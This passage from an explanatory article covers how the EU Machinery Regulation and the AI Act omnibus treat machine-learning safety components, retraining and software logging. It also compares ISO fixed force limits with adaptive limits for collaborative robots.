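A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess. Two of them involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the far more common ones that learn during development and then stay fixed.

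If the category includes frozen models, a manufacturer whose frozen vision model decides whether a hand is trapped needs an outside assessment. If not, the manufacturer may be able to do the assessment itself. The broader reading makes more sense for safety, because a frozen model can misjudge a gloved hand as badly as one that is still learning. A hand-coded speed limit falls outside the category on either reading, which gives companies another reason to keep learned software out of the safety function. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission has so far released only draft chapters of its guide to the regulation.

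The regulation also affects retraining. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. Under the regulation, a digital change is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. A factory that retrains a robot on its own recordings could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties. According to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, machines must also keep evidence of every intervention, authorised or not, in the software they need to run safely.

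The EU's AI Act would have added duties for AI safety components. Mondaq's *The Council And Parliament Agree To Slim Down And Delay Parts* reports that legislators agreed in May 2026 to exempt machinery from the Act's direct application and let the Commission add AI requirements under machinery law instead. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* still lists machinery among the products that must comply with the Act by 2 August 2028. It seems to apply the general rule for AI in products to machinery by mistake, since an August article in Social Europe also describes the exemption as law.

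Parliament had wanted to exempt other regulated products too, arguing that these sectors are already heavily regulated and that a second layer of rules would duplicate costs (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*). Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* replies that the Commission has until August 2028 to act and that voluntary standards cannot create legal protection in the meantime. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why.

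The duplication argument is reasonable, but it holds only once the machinery rules contain the missing requirements. Until then, outside assessment of self-evolving components and the duty to log software changes offer some protection, but neither sets a standard for how well a vision model must recognise a hand.

### Fixed limits or limits that adapt

Standards bodies value limits that many companies can apply in the same way. Carole Franklin, who directs robot standards at the Association for Advancing Automation, says the 2025 revision gives clearer guidelines. Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the ISO working group and also works for the robot maker Universal Robots, told The Robot Report that the clarity helps companies integrate robots with confidence. Predictable rules benefit manufacturers commercially, but they also benefit small firms that cannot afford a research team.

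ISO recognizes that some robots carry more risk than others. It contrasts a small, harmful load such as a hot metal bolt with a large, harmless one such as a box of tissues. It expects people to account for these differences in a risk assessment before the robot starts work, whereas many researchers want the robot to respond to them while it runs.

Zanella and colleagues argue that a safety assessment should take into account the task, the surroundings and what the person does. They note that the specification itself describes its limits as based on restricted data and open to revision. Measurements for the force map showed that the specification's formulas both underestimated and overestimated real forces, errors that *Learning body models* (2022) says can lead to needlessly slow work or to danger. But the problem is partly a bad formula, which better measurements can fix without any adaptation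 to the person.

The case for adapting a limit is strongest when the limit depends on the robot's own position. With a force map, the robot can move faster where its arm would hit softly and slower where it would hit hard, and the joint sensors used to select the speed can have a known failure rate. Adapting the limit to the person could allow a larger gain, with speeds up to about six times as high near a free hand, but it requires equally good evidence that the hand is free.

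An adaptive limit is also harder to approve. Kirschner and colleagues estimated that the measurements take five hours or more. If the limit also depends on which of four tools the gripper holds, they take at least twenty, not including tests of whether the robot can tell the tools apart.
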